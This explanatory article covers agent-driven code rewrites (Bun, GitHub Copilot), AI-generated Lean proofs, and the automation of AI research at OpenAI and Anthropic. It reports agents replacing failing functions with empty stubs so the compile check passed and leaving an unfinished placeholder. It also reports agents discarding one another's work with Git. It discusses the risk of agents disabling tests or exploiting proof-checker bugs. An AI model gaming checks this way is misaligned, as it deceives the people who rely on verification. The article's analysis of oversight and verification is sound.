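The harness ran about 100 test files at a time and saved the error output of each failing test. One agent proposed a repair, two reviewed it and another applied their suggestions. Later, a similar loop worked through failures on the project's test servers, which cover six combinations of operating system and processor. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 within two days of the first run there. All six platforms passed on May 14.

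Sumner's rule was to fix the process that produced bad code, not the code itself. About two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing a copy of the project began running Git commands that set aside or discard unsaved changes, which could wipe out one another's work. He had the workflow's instructions changed to forbid those commands.

When Sumner asked for all the code to compile, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. These compiled, so the automatic check accepted code that did nothing. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

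Some of the tests start 10,000 processes or write gigabytes to disk. Instructions were not enough to isolate them, so he used limits enforced by the operating system. The machine still crashed several times.

### What he checked before merging

For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched the workflows and read their output. He checked whether the reviewing agents were catching differences between the old and new code, and whether the writing agents were following the guides. He also read a lot of the Rust alongside the original Zig, though far from all of it.

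He required every test to pass on all six platforms before he would accept the result. On Linux, about 60,600 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Before merging, he also confirmed that the tests were really running and tried various commands on his own machine. Checking that the tests ran took little effort, but the method depended on it, because an agent whose job is to stop tests failing could do so by switching them off. Sumner reports that the agents did not skip or delete any tests.

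Merging the rewrite committed the team to it, but he put off the public release, which would have committed Bun's users as well.

### The defects that got through

By July the team had fixed all 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked in the old version and broke in the new one. Most came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently. For example, both languages have a statement that checks whether an assumption holds. The expression inside it always ran in Bun's Zig code, but in the Rust version it ran only in the builds that developers use for debugging. One such expression also updated the list of files that a browser should reload, so reloading worked for developers but failed in some cases for users.

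Line-by-line review might well have missed this, because the two lines match. It would have had a better chance of catching another regression. The old code set the size of a storage block to 2,048. An agent wrote 64 and added a comment saying this was a placeholder until a later phase supplied the real value, but that never happened. As a result, the number of long file names Bun could store fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000, too few for some real projects. The tests missed the problem because they included no project that large, but anybody who read the comment would have known the job was unfinished.

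Nineteen faults is a small number for roughly 780,000 lines of Rust, but it includes only the ones people had found by early July, when the new version was still a preview. The preview did get serious use, because Claude Code had run on it since June 17. Willison found the unreleased version number inside his own copy of Claude Code. Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed" the switch. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one, although some of those fixes came from work after the merge.

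The team went on using software that feeds unusual input to Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, to look for faults. After 100 billion runs, this had led to about 15 proposed repairs. Claude writes these repairs and people review them, which is practical for 15 small changes but wasn't for a million lines.

### GitHub replaced its program piece by piece

GitHub rebuilt a comparable amount of code using a slower approach. The program was the harness that runs the Copilot agent's sessions, tools and model calls. Stephen Toub, an engineer at GitHub's owner, Microsoft, led the work. In GitHub's own account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), he writes that such a rewrite "wasn't affordable before agents". The figures in the table come from Sumner, Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) and InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot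 Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026).

| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot harness |
|---|---|---|
| Change of language | Zig to Rust | TypeScript to Rust |
| Size of the new code | about 780,000 lines | more than 800,000 lines |
| Elapsed time | 11 days | about 14.5 weeks |
| Lead engineer's time | most of the 11 days | about three weeks |
| AI cost | about $165,000 | about $120,000 |
| Estimate without agents | three engineers for a year | a whole team for a year or two |
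| Switch to the new code | one merge | 128 pull requests |

GitHub's project took nine times as long on the calendar, but the two lead engineers spent similar amounts of their own time. Most of the difference lies in how each team switched to the new code. GitHub moved one component at a time into the main version of the program, where old TypeScript and new Rust ran side by side, and shipped 135 releases along the way. Users therefore used each new part while most of the program was still the old one, and a fault that appeared after a release had fewer possible causes. Sumner had rejected this approach because it needs temporary code to connect the old and new parts, so he had to rely on his tests to find faults before the switch.

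Both routes avoid a long-standing problem with rewrites, which is that colleagues keep adding features to the old program and somebody has to add them to the new one too. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how this can turn a nine-month estimate into two years or more. During an 11-day rewrite, the old program hardly changes. GitHub's approach gradually removed the old program, so there was less and less of it to keep up with.

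GitHub promoted the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) calls this true only "in a narrow sense", since teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the harness to other programs. He also points out that no human read all 800,000 lines. The pull requests must have averaged more than 6,000 lines, and Toub would have had to read over 100 lines a minute, full time, to get through them all in his three weeks.

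### Keeping a run going for days

No single model held all of either program in its context, and a long conversation can lose its early instructions when the harness condenses it. Sumner's agents instead shared files that outlasted any one agent. The two guides recorded how to translate, the saved error lists recorded what remained, and Git recorded what was finished. A new agent could start work after reading the guide and one item on the list. It also started without a record of earlier agents' mistakes, and seeing such a record can make further mistakes more likely.

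The agents were divided into writers and reviewers so that none judged its own work. Osmani (2026), in *Long-running Agents*, recommends separate planners, workers and judges because an agent tends to approve its own work and may declare the task complete too early. In Bun's case, Sumner did most of the planning, and the compiler and the tests were the final check on whether a step was complete.

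A long run also has to survive crashes. When an ordinary coding agent crashes, "you look at what happened and tell it to continue", according to Earendil's *Pi Durable* (2026), but this only works if someone is there. Prakash (2026) describes a method that doesn't need anyone present in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website. The harness records the result of every step that touches the outside world. After a crash, it restarts the program and skips the steps that already have a recorded result, which restores the agent's earlier state.

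Prakash's example is an agent that orders parts for a factory. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for delivery. If the machine restarts on the second day, the harness takes the quotes from its record instead of asking the suppliers again. With the same record, waiting at a human checkpoint uses little compute, because the agent can stop running while the manager decides and resume when the answer arrives, whether that takes two minutes or two days.

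But "durable is not the same as correct", as Prakash writes. The world may change while the agent waits, or an action may have an outcome that the agent doesn't see. If the supplier raises its price after the manager has approved the old one, an agent that resumes exactly where it stopped would act on an outdated approval. If the connection fails just after the supplier accepts the order but before the harness records it, the harness will find no result when it restarts and may order the parts twice.

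Saved notes can preserve mistakes in the same way. If Bun's translation guide had contained a wrong rule, the rule would have survived every crash, and agents would have applied it across 1,448 files. That is a good reason for a person to spend hours on the guide, even when they can't read all the code.

### Why rewriting suits agents

Somebody has to decide what a new program should do, and often people find out only by trying it. In a rewrite, most of those decisions have already been made. Engineer's Codex observes that the existing application acts as a specification. The new version is correct if it gives the same output as the old one for the same input, and software can check this without a person.

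Bun's test suite was unusually well suited to checking the translation. The tests are in TypeScript, not Zig, so the team could run them unchanged on the Rust version. They also existed before the translation began, so the agents were not writing the tests for their own work. In *Grit*, Chacon describes using agents to port all of Git to Rust, continuing until the port passed Git's entire test suite.

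Sometimes a team can compare the old and new programs directly. In February 2026, Willison reported on a port of the JavaScript engine in Ladybird, a web browser. Its developer required the old and new versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output, a stricter check than most test suites provide. But the port was much less autonomous than Bun's. The developer gave the agents hundreds of small prompts, and in two weeks they produced about 25,000 lines of Rust, roughly a thirtieth of Bun's total.

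A good automatic check therefore lets people step back, but they don't have to. Ladybird's developer wanted to decide what the Rust code should look like, which can't be judged by checking that the output is identical.

### What a passing test suite leaves out

Tests, unlike a formal proof, leave some inputs unchecked. Engineer's Codex warns that an old system's "hidden behavior is exactly what agents miss". Users may depend on some undocumented quirk. For example, Bun used to ignore a stray last byte in certain text files, but the Rust version crashed on those files.

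Gorman (2026), in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, suspects that many people who say their agents work unattended for days haven't noticed that the code is broken. He recommends mutation testing, which means deliberately putting small faults into a program and counting how many the tests catch. If the tests catch few, passing them is weak evidence that the code works. His objection applies most to new programs for which agents also wrote the tests. It applies less to Bun, which has a large existing test suite and weeks of use inside Claude Code. But Sumner reports no mutation testing, so nobody outside the team can say what share of faults those 1.4 million checks would catch.

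A program can also work correctly and still be hard to work on. The next programmer may not be able to follow it, or may have to make the same change in five places. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measures this with coding tasks that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote from their own projects. The maintainers, who decide what enters a project, spent over 40 hours on each task and defined what they would accept. Their criteria include style, the quality of the tests, and whether the change keeps to its purpose. Some criteria are blockers, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero.

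Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has stricter criteria and larger tasks than the previous edition, version 1.1. Its model solutions change 89% more lines on average.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |

These are weighted scores, so 45.5% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the changes. The change in the gap between models is more informative. The first and last of these four were seven points apart on the old version and 19 points apart on the new one. Models that score similarly on smaller changes differ considerably when the changes are larger and the standard is higher, but Cognition altered both at once, so the scores can't show which mattered more. Cognition, which also sells a coding agent called Devin, says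 its experience with customers is consistent with these results, as models have trouble inferring what a user wants and anticipating the long-term effects of a change.

FrontierCode is a poor guide to the translation of Bun itself, because the agents had a design to copy. Sumner argues that anyone who understood the Zig code can understand the Rust, and the short samples he prints match closely. But the new program also inherits the old one's structure. About 4% of its Rust is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't give its usual guarantees about memory. Sumner's team plans to reduce that share and gradually rewrite the code in a style more natural to Rust. The team can still use the tests to check whether each change breaks something, but it can no longer use the old program as a model of good code, so somebody on the team has to judge what good code would look like.

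## Mathematics by teams of agents, checked by computer

Bun's tests could not cover every input, but a mathematical proof has to hold in every case. Software can now check very long proofs in full. In 2026, this let mathematicians accept AI solutions to famous problems before anyone had read them through.

### How a proof checker works

Published proofs skip steps that an expert can fill in. A formal proof skips nothing, and Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that it has so many steps that mathematicians generally leave the checking to software. The program they use most is Lean, a language for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. This line is a complete theorem in Lean:

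```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The word "swap" is a name, and the brackets introduce *a* and *b*, which stand for any two natural numbers, so this one line covers every pair. The statement is between the second colon and `:=`, and the proof comes after `:=`. The proof cites a fact from Lean's library, that the order of addition doesn't matter. Lean applies this fact to *a* and *b* and accepts the line because the result matches the statement. If the statement were *a* + *b* = *a*, Lean would reject the line.

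Longer proofs combine many such steps. They can also cite Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, so nobody has to prove the basics again.

Every proof in Lean has to pass the kernel, a small program that checks only whether each step follows. People can therefore accept a proof they haven't read, from an author they have no reason to trust, as long as they trust the kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports a short spike in 2026 in newly found bugs in the kernel and other Lean checkers, as AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof it had been asked for. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not yet seen an agent try this unless told to. The usual protection is to run the same proof through several checkers written by different programmers, which are unlikely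 to share a bug. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, also comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

Until recently, formal proofs took too much work for most mathematicians. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's models produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results.

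### What people still have to read

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file. A person still has to check that the statement is the intended one, by reading it, the definitions it uses and the list of assumptions.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which no natural numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, although Lean accepts it as meaningful.

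That error would become apparent because nobody could prove the false statement. An error that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If the author corrected the zeros but limited *n* to multiples of four, Lean would accept a proof that follows from Fermat's seventeenth-century work, and a careless reader might think it proved the whole theorem.

The definitions behind a formal statement can take far longer to read than the statement itself. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. For a recent AI proof of the classification of finite simple groups, about 5,600 lines of definitions matter. The Xena post reports that its author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them.

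The assumptions are easier to check. An author can add an unproved axiom, or write the word "sorry" where a proof should be, and the Lean file will still compile. Sumner's agents did something similar when they wrote empty functions to get Bun to compile. But Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and such gaps show up in that list.

Readers also have to compare the file with its accompanying paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, about 45% of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of its corollaries. A sign error has since forced the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code.

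### The human part in three results

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long asked whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether *n* on-off switches can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves three switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999 held that no method could do fundamentally better, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it.

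The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points at which the zeta function equals zero, which help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and published 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper.

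| | Navier–Stokes | 3-SAT | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | September 8 | October 26 | November 20 |
| Who chose the problem | OpenAI's staff | presumably Anthropic's staff | Alpöge |
| Who steered | OpenAI's staff, by directing groups of agents | nobody, for the core algorithm | Alpöge, then increasingly Claude |
| Who wrote the Lean proof | GPT-6 Astra | AI models | Alpöge and Claude |
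| Who compared the formal statement with the intended one | OpenAI names no outside reader | AI models | experts in Lean and number theory |
| Who certified the result | OpenAI | Anthropic | Lean's community, the next day |

On September 1, OpenAI's staff set agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem, about fluids without friction, in about 50 hours. The staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents over from the other problems and gave them the new solution to build on. They also used Codex to collect each group's best ideas and pass them to other groups, one of which found the proof.

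The group working on Navier–Stokes had about 10,000 agents, and the solution came 88 hours after the first agents started. In that time the agents sent 2.7 million messages, an average of eight to nine a second, so nobody could have approved each step. Staff instead decided where to use the computing power, which cost millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

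People did much less on 3-SAT. Anthropic's provenance statement says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 "with 14M output tokens and no human input". Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The statement doesn't say who gave the model the problem. OpenAI's agents produced about 9,000 times as much text on Navier–Stokes, so the size of an AI effort doesn't reliably show how much people guided it.

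Alpöge contributed mathematical ideas. In a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says he set the line of attack, combining two ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting, and found the right place to apply them. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline begins on October 6 with a result from OpenAI and ends on November 16. Nobody has reported giving Claude the problem without him, so it's hard to know how much his guidance mattered. Anthropic says the human input to an earlier result about the zeta function was mostly messages such as "keep going". Two of its mathematicians, including Alpöge, then examined the work.

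### Why one proof took a day to certify

Reading Alpöge's proof at 500 lines an hour would take about 17 working years. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof the day after he released it.

They could do this because the statement was already in Mathlib. It says that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part one half. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described the formal statement more than a year earlier, and experts had vetted it. Since people wrote the statement before any proof existed, nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem had exactly this statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers accepted an exported copy that could not run any malicious code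 hidden in the original.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes checking the proof himself at the University of Waterloo. He scanned all 175,187 files for hidden assumptions and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel accepted every file, and a second kernel by a different author accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results that the theorems rely on. Rubinstein ran the checks with Claude Code, a product of the company whose proof he was checking. This matters little, because ordinary programs produced the results and he published the scripts, so anyone can repeat the checks.

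On November 25, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version about 76,000 lines long, roughly 220 times shorter than the original. Six kernels accepted it, and its theorem statements are identical to the original ones, so nobody had to vet them again.

Lean has also accepted the 3-SAT proof, but people had much more to read, because a statement about how fast an algorithm runs has to define a computer and count its steps. Anthropic's Lean file uses a theoretical model of a computer, while the paper gives the running time on a model of an ordinary one. Anthropic warns in its notes on the file that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says". AI models compared the file with the paper, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). A copy of the model that wrote the formal statement may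 well share its misreadings.

Volunteers took over much of the reading. Totó Busnello read the formal statement by hand but did not compare it with the paper. Carlos Toledo reported checks that connect the two models of a computer, using a bridge that Claude agents wrote. Three complexity theorists recruited by OpenAI, including the two who proposed the hypothesis, are examining the refutation but had not reported by late November. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, considers it "safe to assume now that the exponential-time hypothesis is toast".

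OpenAI found a similar algorithm on the same day as Anthropic. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider read OpenAI's Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, though with a slightly slower running time than OpenAI's paper gives. That running time is still fast enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH).

Volunteers could finish in a day only because the part that needed human judgment was short and people had already judged it. It must also have helped that the Riemann hypothesis attracts more volunteers than any question about algorithms.

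### Usefulness and understanding

A checked proof can be correct and still have no practical use. The new 3-SAT running time is

$$2^{\,O\left(n\,\frac{\log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}}\right)}$$

The fraction in the exponent tends to zero as *n* grows, so the algorithm eventually beats 2ⁿ, but the fraction shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant hidden in the *O* set to 1, the fraction is still 1 for 65,536 switches, and it falls to one half only when the number of switches has 78 digits. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's version, which has the same running time, tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches or conditions, which is too many for any computer to store. The result matters because many theorems relied on the hypothesis, and only people who know the field can judge how much it matters.

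Understanding also takes longer than checking. Rubinstein is writing a guide to the Riemann proof with the help of three AI systems. Its second version was 265 pages long and still assumed 13 steps without proving them outright. Williams expects mathematicians to spend months looking for the ideas in the proof, and says it is so long and rough that no one can yet tell how widely those ideas will apply.

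### A discovery that no program could certify

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic formed a biology group with its own laboratory. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) announced one of the group's first results in September. About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours, with "only high-level direction" from Anthropic's scientists. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one agent noticed a pattern of repeated DNA by eye, which led to the discovery of a new enzyme system.

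The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, which scientists also first noticed as an odd repeat in DNA. The resemblance makes the discovery interesting, but nobody knows what the new system does. Bassi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that it is therefore also unclear whether the system is useful.

Software can confirm that the repeats are in the database and that an enzyme gene lies next to them. It can't determine from the sequence what the enzymes do in a living cell, so someone has to make them and run experiments. More agents might have found ten such systems in the same 21 hours, but the laboratory would still have had to test each one.

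A team can therefore safely drop more human review when an automatic check covers more of the claim. For the Riemann hypothesis, the check covered everything except a short statement and some well-known definitions, so people could skip 17 million lines. For 3-SAT, people had to review a longer and less familiar set of definitions. The DNA search did not settle what the discovery means. A more capable model doesn't by itself make it safe to drop more review. Someone also has to build a better check, as Mathlib's contributors did for years before any AI could use it.

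### Disputes over credit

Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not where its idea came from. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked with Alpöge for about a year on an approach by the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Scientific American reports that they used it on August 15 to solve the problem for fluids without friction. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up Navier–Stokes after learning that he and Alpöge were using a specific method on the related problem.

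OpenAI denies this. It says it began its effort after hearing a rumour that Millennium problems had been solved, and realised only later that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. According to the company, neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair published it, and the proofs differ significantly. OpenAI can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. It acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the frictionless problem with an outside force.

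Even by OpenAI's account, the rumour was of some use, because it suggested that problems of this kind were within reach just as the company was deciding where to spend millions of dollars. On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result of their own.

The enzyme discovery led to a similar dispute. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a University of Copenhagen team had been sharing its research with Claude. One of the team's scientists, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, said the finding matched their work. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more closely than Anthropic suggested.

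According to Axios, the Navier–Stokes dispute raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. Outsiders can hardly answer it, because the companies hold the logs and training data. OpenAI offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts. These could show what the staff told the agents, but not what the model had already learned in training.

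## Automating AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's logs also record how its own researchers use agents to build the next models. Some of that work, such as making a training program run faster, can be checked quickly and automatically. Choosing which idea deserves a large share of the company's computers, by contrast, is a decision that has no such check for months. OpenAI has published data on what its researchers delegate and how often the agents succeed. Anthropic has let METR examine whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress.

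### The goals the companies have set

The Information reported that in the autumn of 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected AI to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, announced that the company had reached the first goal.

It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated AI researcher planned for 2028 would work under human supervision to advance both deep learning, the technique behind current models, and alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Unlike the intern, it would have to find tasks worth doing.

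The definition of an intern does not include a success rate. In October, OpenAI's agents finished about a third of tasks that take a person four to eight hours without help, and they presumably finish a smaller share of tasks that take days. The company can fairly say that its agents carry out tasks that take days, but not that they do so reliably.

OpenAI gives several reasons to automate AI research further. Automated research could make advanced AI cheaper, and the same system could work on alignment, protect critical infrastructure and develop defences against dangerous agents. But OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one. Safety work may not keep pace, and more capable systems can be harder to monitor. OpenAI therefore says it will go further only with continued human control and informed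 democratic choices, and promises to slow or stop work that it can't make safe enough.

In an essay he published the same day, Pachocki wrote more bluntly that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026).

Automated researchers may be less useful for solving alignment than some people hope, because agents do best when someone can quickly check their results, and it is hard to check whether a proposed method would make a future model trustworthy. Automation could therefore speed up a company's progress on capabilities a lot and its progress on safety only slightly.

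Anthropic describes its aim mainly in terms of what it wants to avoid. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that AI systems have begun to automate more of their own development, and notes that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for coordination to slow frontier AI development. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, predicted in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was a few years away.

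### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI published its second *Research acceleration* report (2026) on November 18. The October and March figures below come from The Rundown AI's summary of it, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and the August figures come from the September report.

| | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of two to four human hours finished without intervention | 23% (March) | 46% |
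| Tasks of four to eight human hours finished without intervention | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Median agent use per researcher per day, at list prices | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Agent running time per day of human work | 3.1 workdays (mid-August) | 5.7 workdays |

According to the September report, OpenAI measured success in its earlier data with an AI classifier that read the sessions, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome the classifier couldn't establish. That probably favours tasks with a clear result, on which agents tend to do better. "Researcher" covers everyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

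That report also counted successes in which a person helped. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. The 35% in the table excludes these assisted successes, so it understates how often agents are useful on tasks of that length.

Agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the stage at which a finished model answers requests. The inference failures count against the idea that slow feedback holds agents back, because engineers can test inference code and time how fast it runs, often within minutes. Something else must make this work hard, possibly the need to fit the code into a large private system that no model saw in training.

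The running time shows how much work agents do but not how good it is. Researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop", a common name for careless machine-made work. A colleague can easily spend an hour dealing with a poor analysis that an agent produced in ten minutes.

In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that many respondents did not see agents mainly as a source of low-quality work.

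### How a change of tasks could raise the success rate

The doubling of the success rate between March and October could be due to better agents or to researchers learning which tasks to give them. The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over the period, so the data can't separate the two explanations.

The rates by kind of work show how strong this effect could be. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of training-run checks and 25% of inference coding tasks, and never improve. Researchers who delegate only the coding see a success rate of 25%. If they later hand over checks as well, until checks make up 39% of the total, the rate becomes

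$$0.39\times 79\% + 0.61\times 25\% \approx 46\%$$

The rise in this invented example is close to the one OpenAI measured, even though the model in the example did not improve. Actual delegation did shift partly in this direction. The September report lists the monitoring of runs among the uses that grew most between January and August.

Other changes would have lowered the success rate. OpenAI says researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks. OpenAI sorts tasks by length, which corrects for part of that shift, but a three-hour task in October may still be more open-ended than one in March. People who trust an agent more tend to give it harder work, so its success rate can fall even as it improves.

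OpenAI could measure how much its agents improved between March and October by giving October's agents the requests from March, with the code and data as they stood then. It could also estimate how much of its researchers' work the agents can do by asking researchers to delegate a random sample of their tasks, including those they would normally do themselves.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

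METR tried to find out whether Anthropic builds better models sooner, which a success rate for delegated tasks doesn't measure. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

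Anthropic could redact anything in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that was not already public. The report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they rested on missing evidence. According to the report, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

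Most of the information that remains public concerns Anthropic's score on its own version of Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. METR estimates that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR does the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's older scores understate how good its models already were, in which case progress has sped up less than it seems, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

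METR's guess is that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Applied to the main estimate, that gives

$$1 + 0.8\times(1.9-1)\approx 1.7$$

so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, according to Lorica, but thinks causes other than AI mattered more in late 2025. The 80% is a judgment, since nobody ran a second Anthropic without agents, and outsiders can't examine the main reasons for it.

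Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, which counts in the estimate's favour. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year, though Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

A factor of two also matters in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules, which define a threshold of dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic reaches this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI's work on research is a plausible cause of the speedup.

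Anthropic's public risk report of August said that AI had produced a significant speed-up, but of less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

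In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the public evidence shows that Anthropic has passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its public share offering that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

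Because the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, measurement can't establish whether the company is above or below two. Someone at Anthropic has to decide, and if they decide the company has crossed that threshold, it would have to meet the stricter conditions. This gives Anthropic a reason to wait for more data, which is a good argument for letting outsiders see the private estimates.

### How much faster the researchers would have to work

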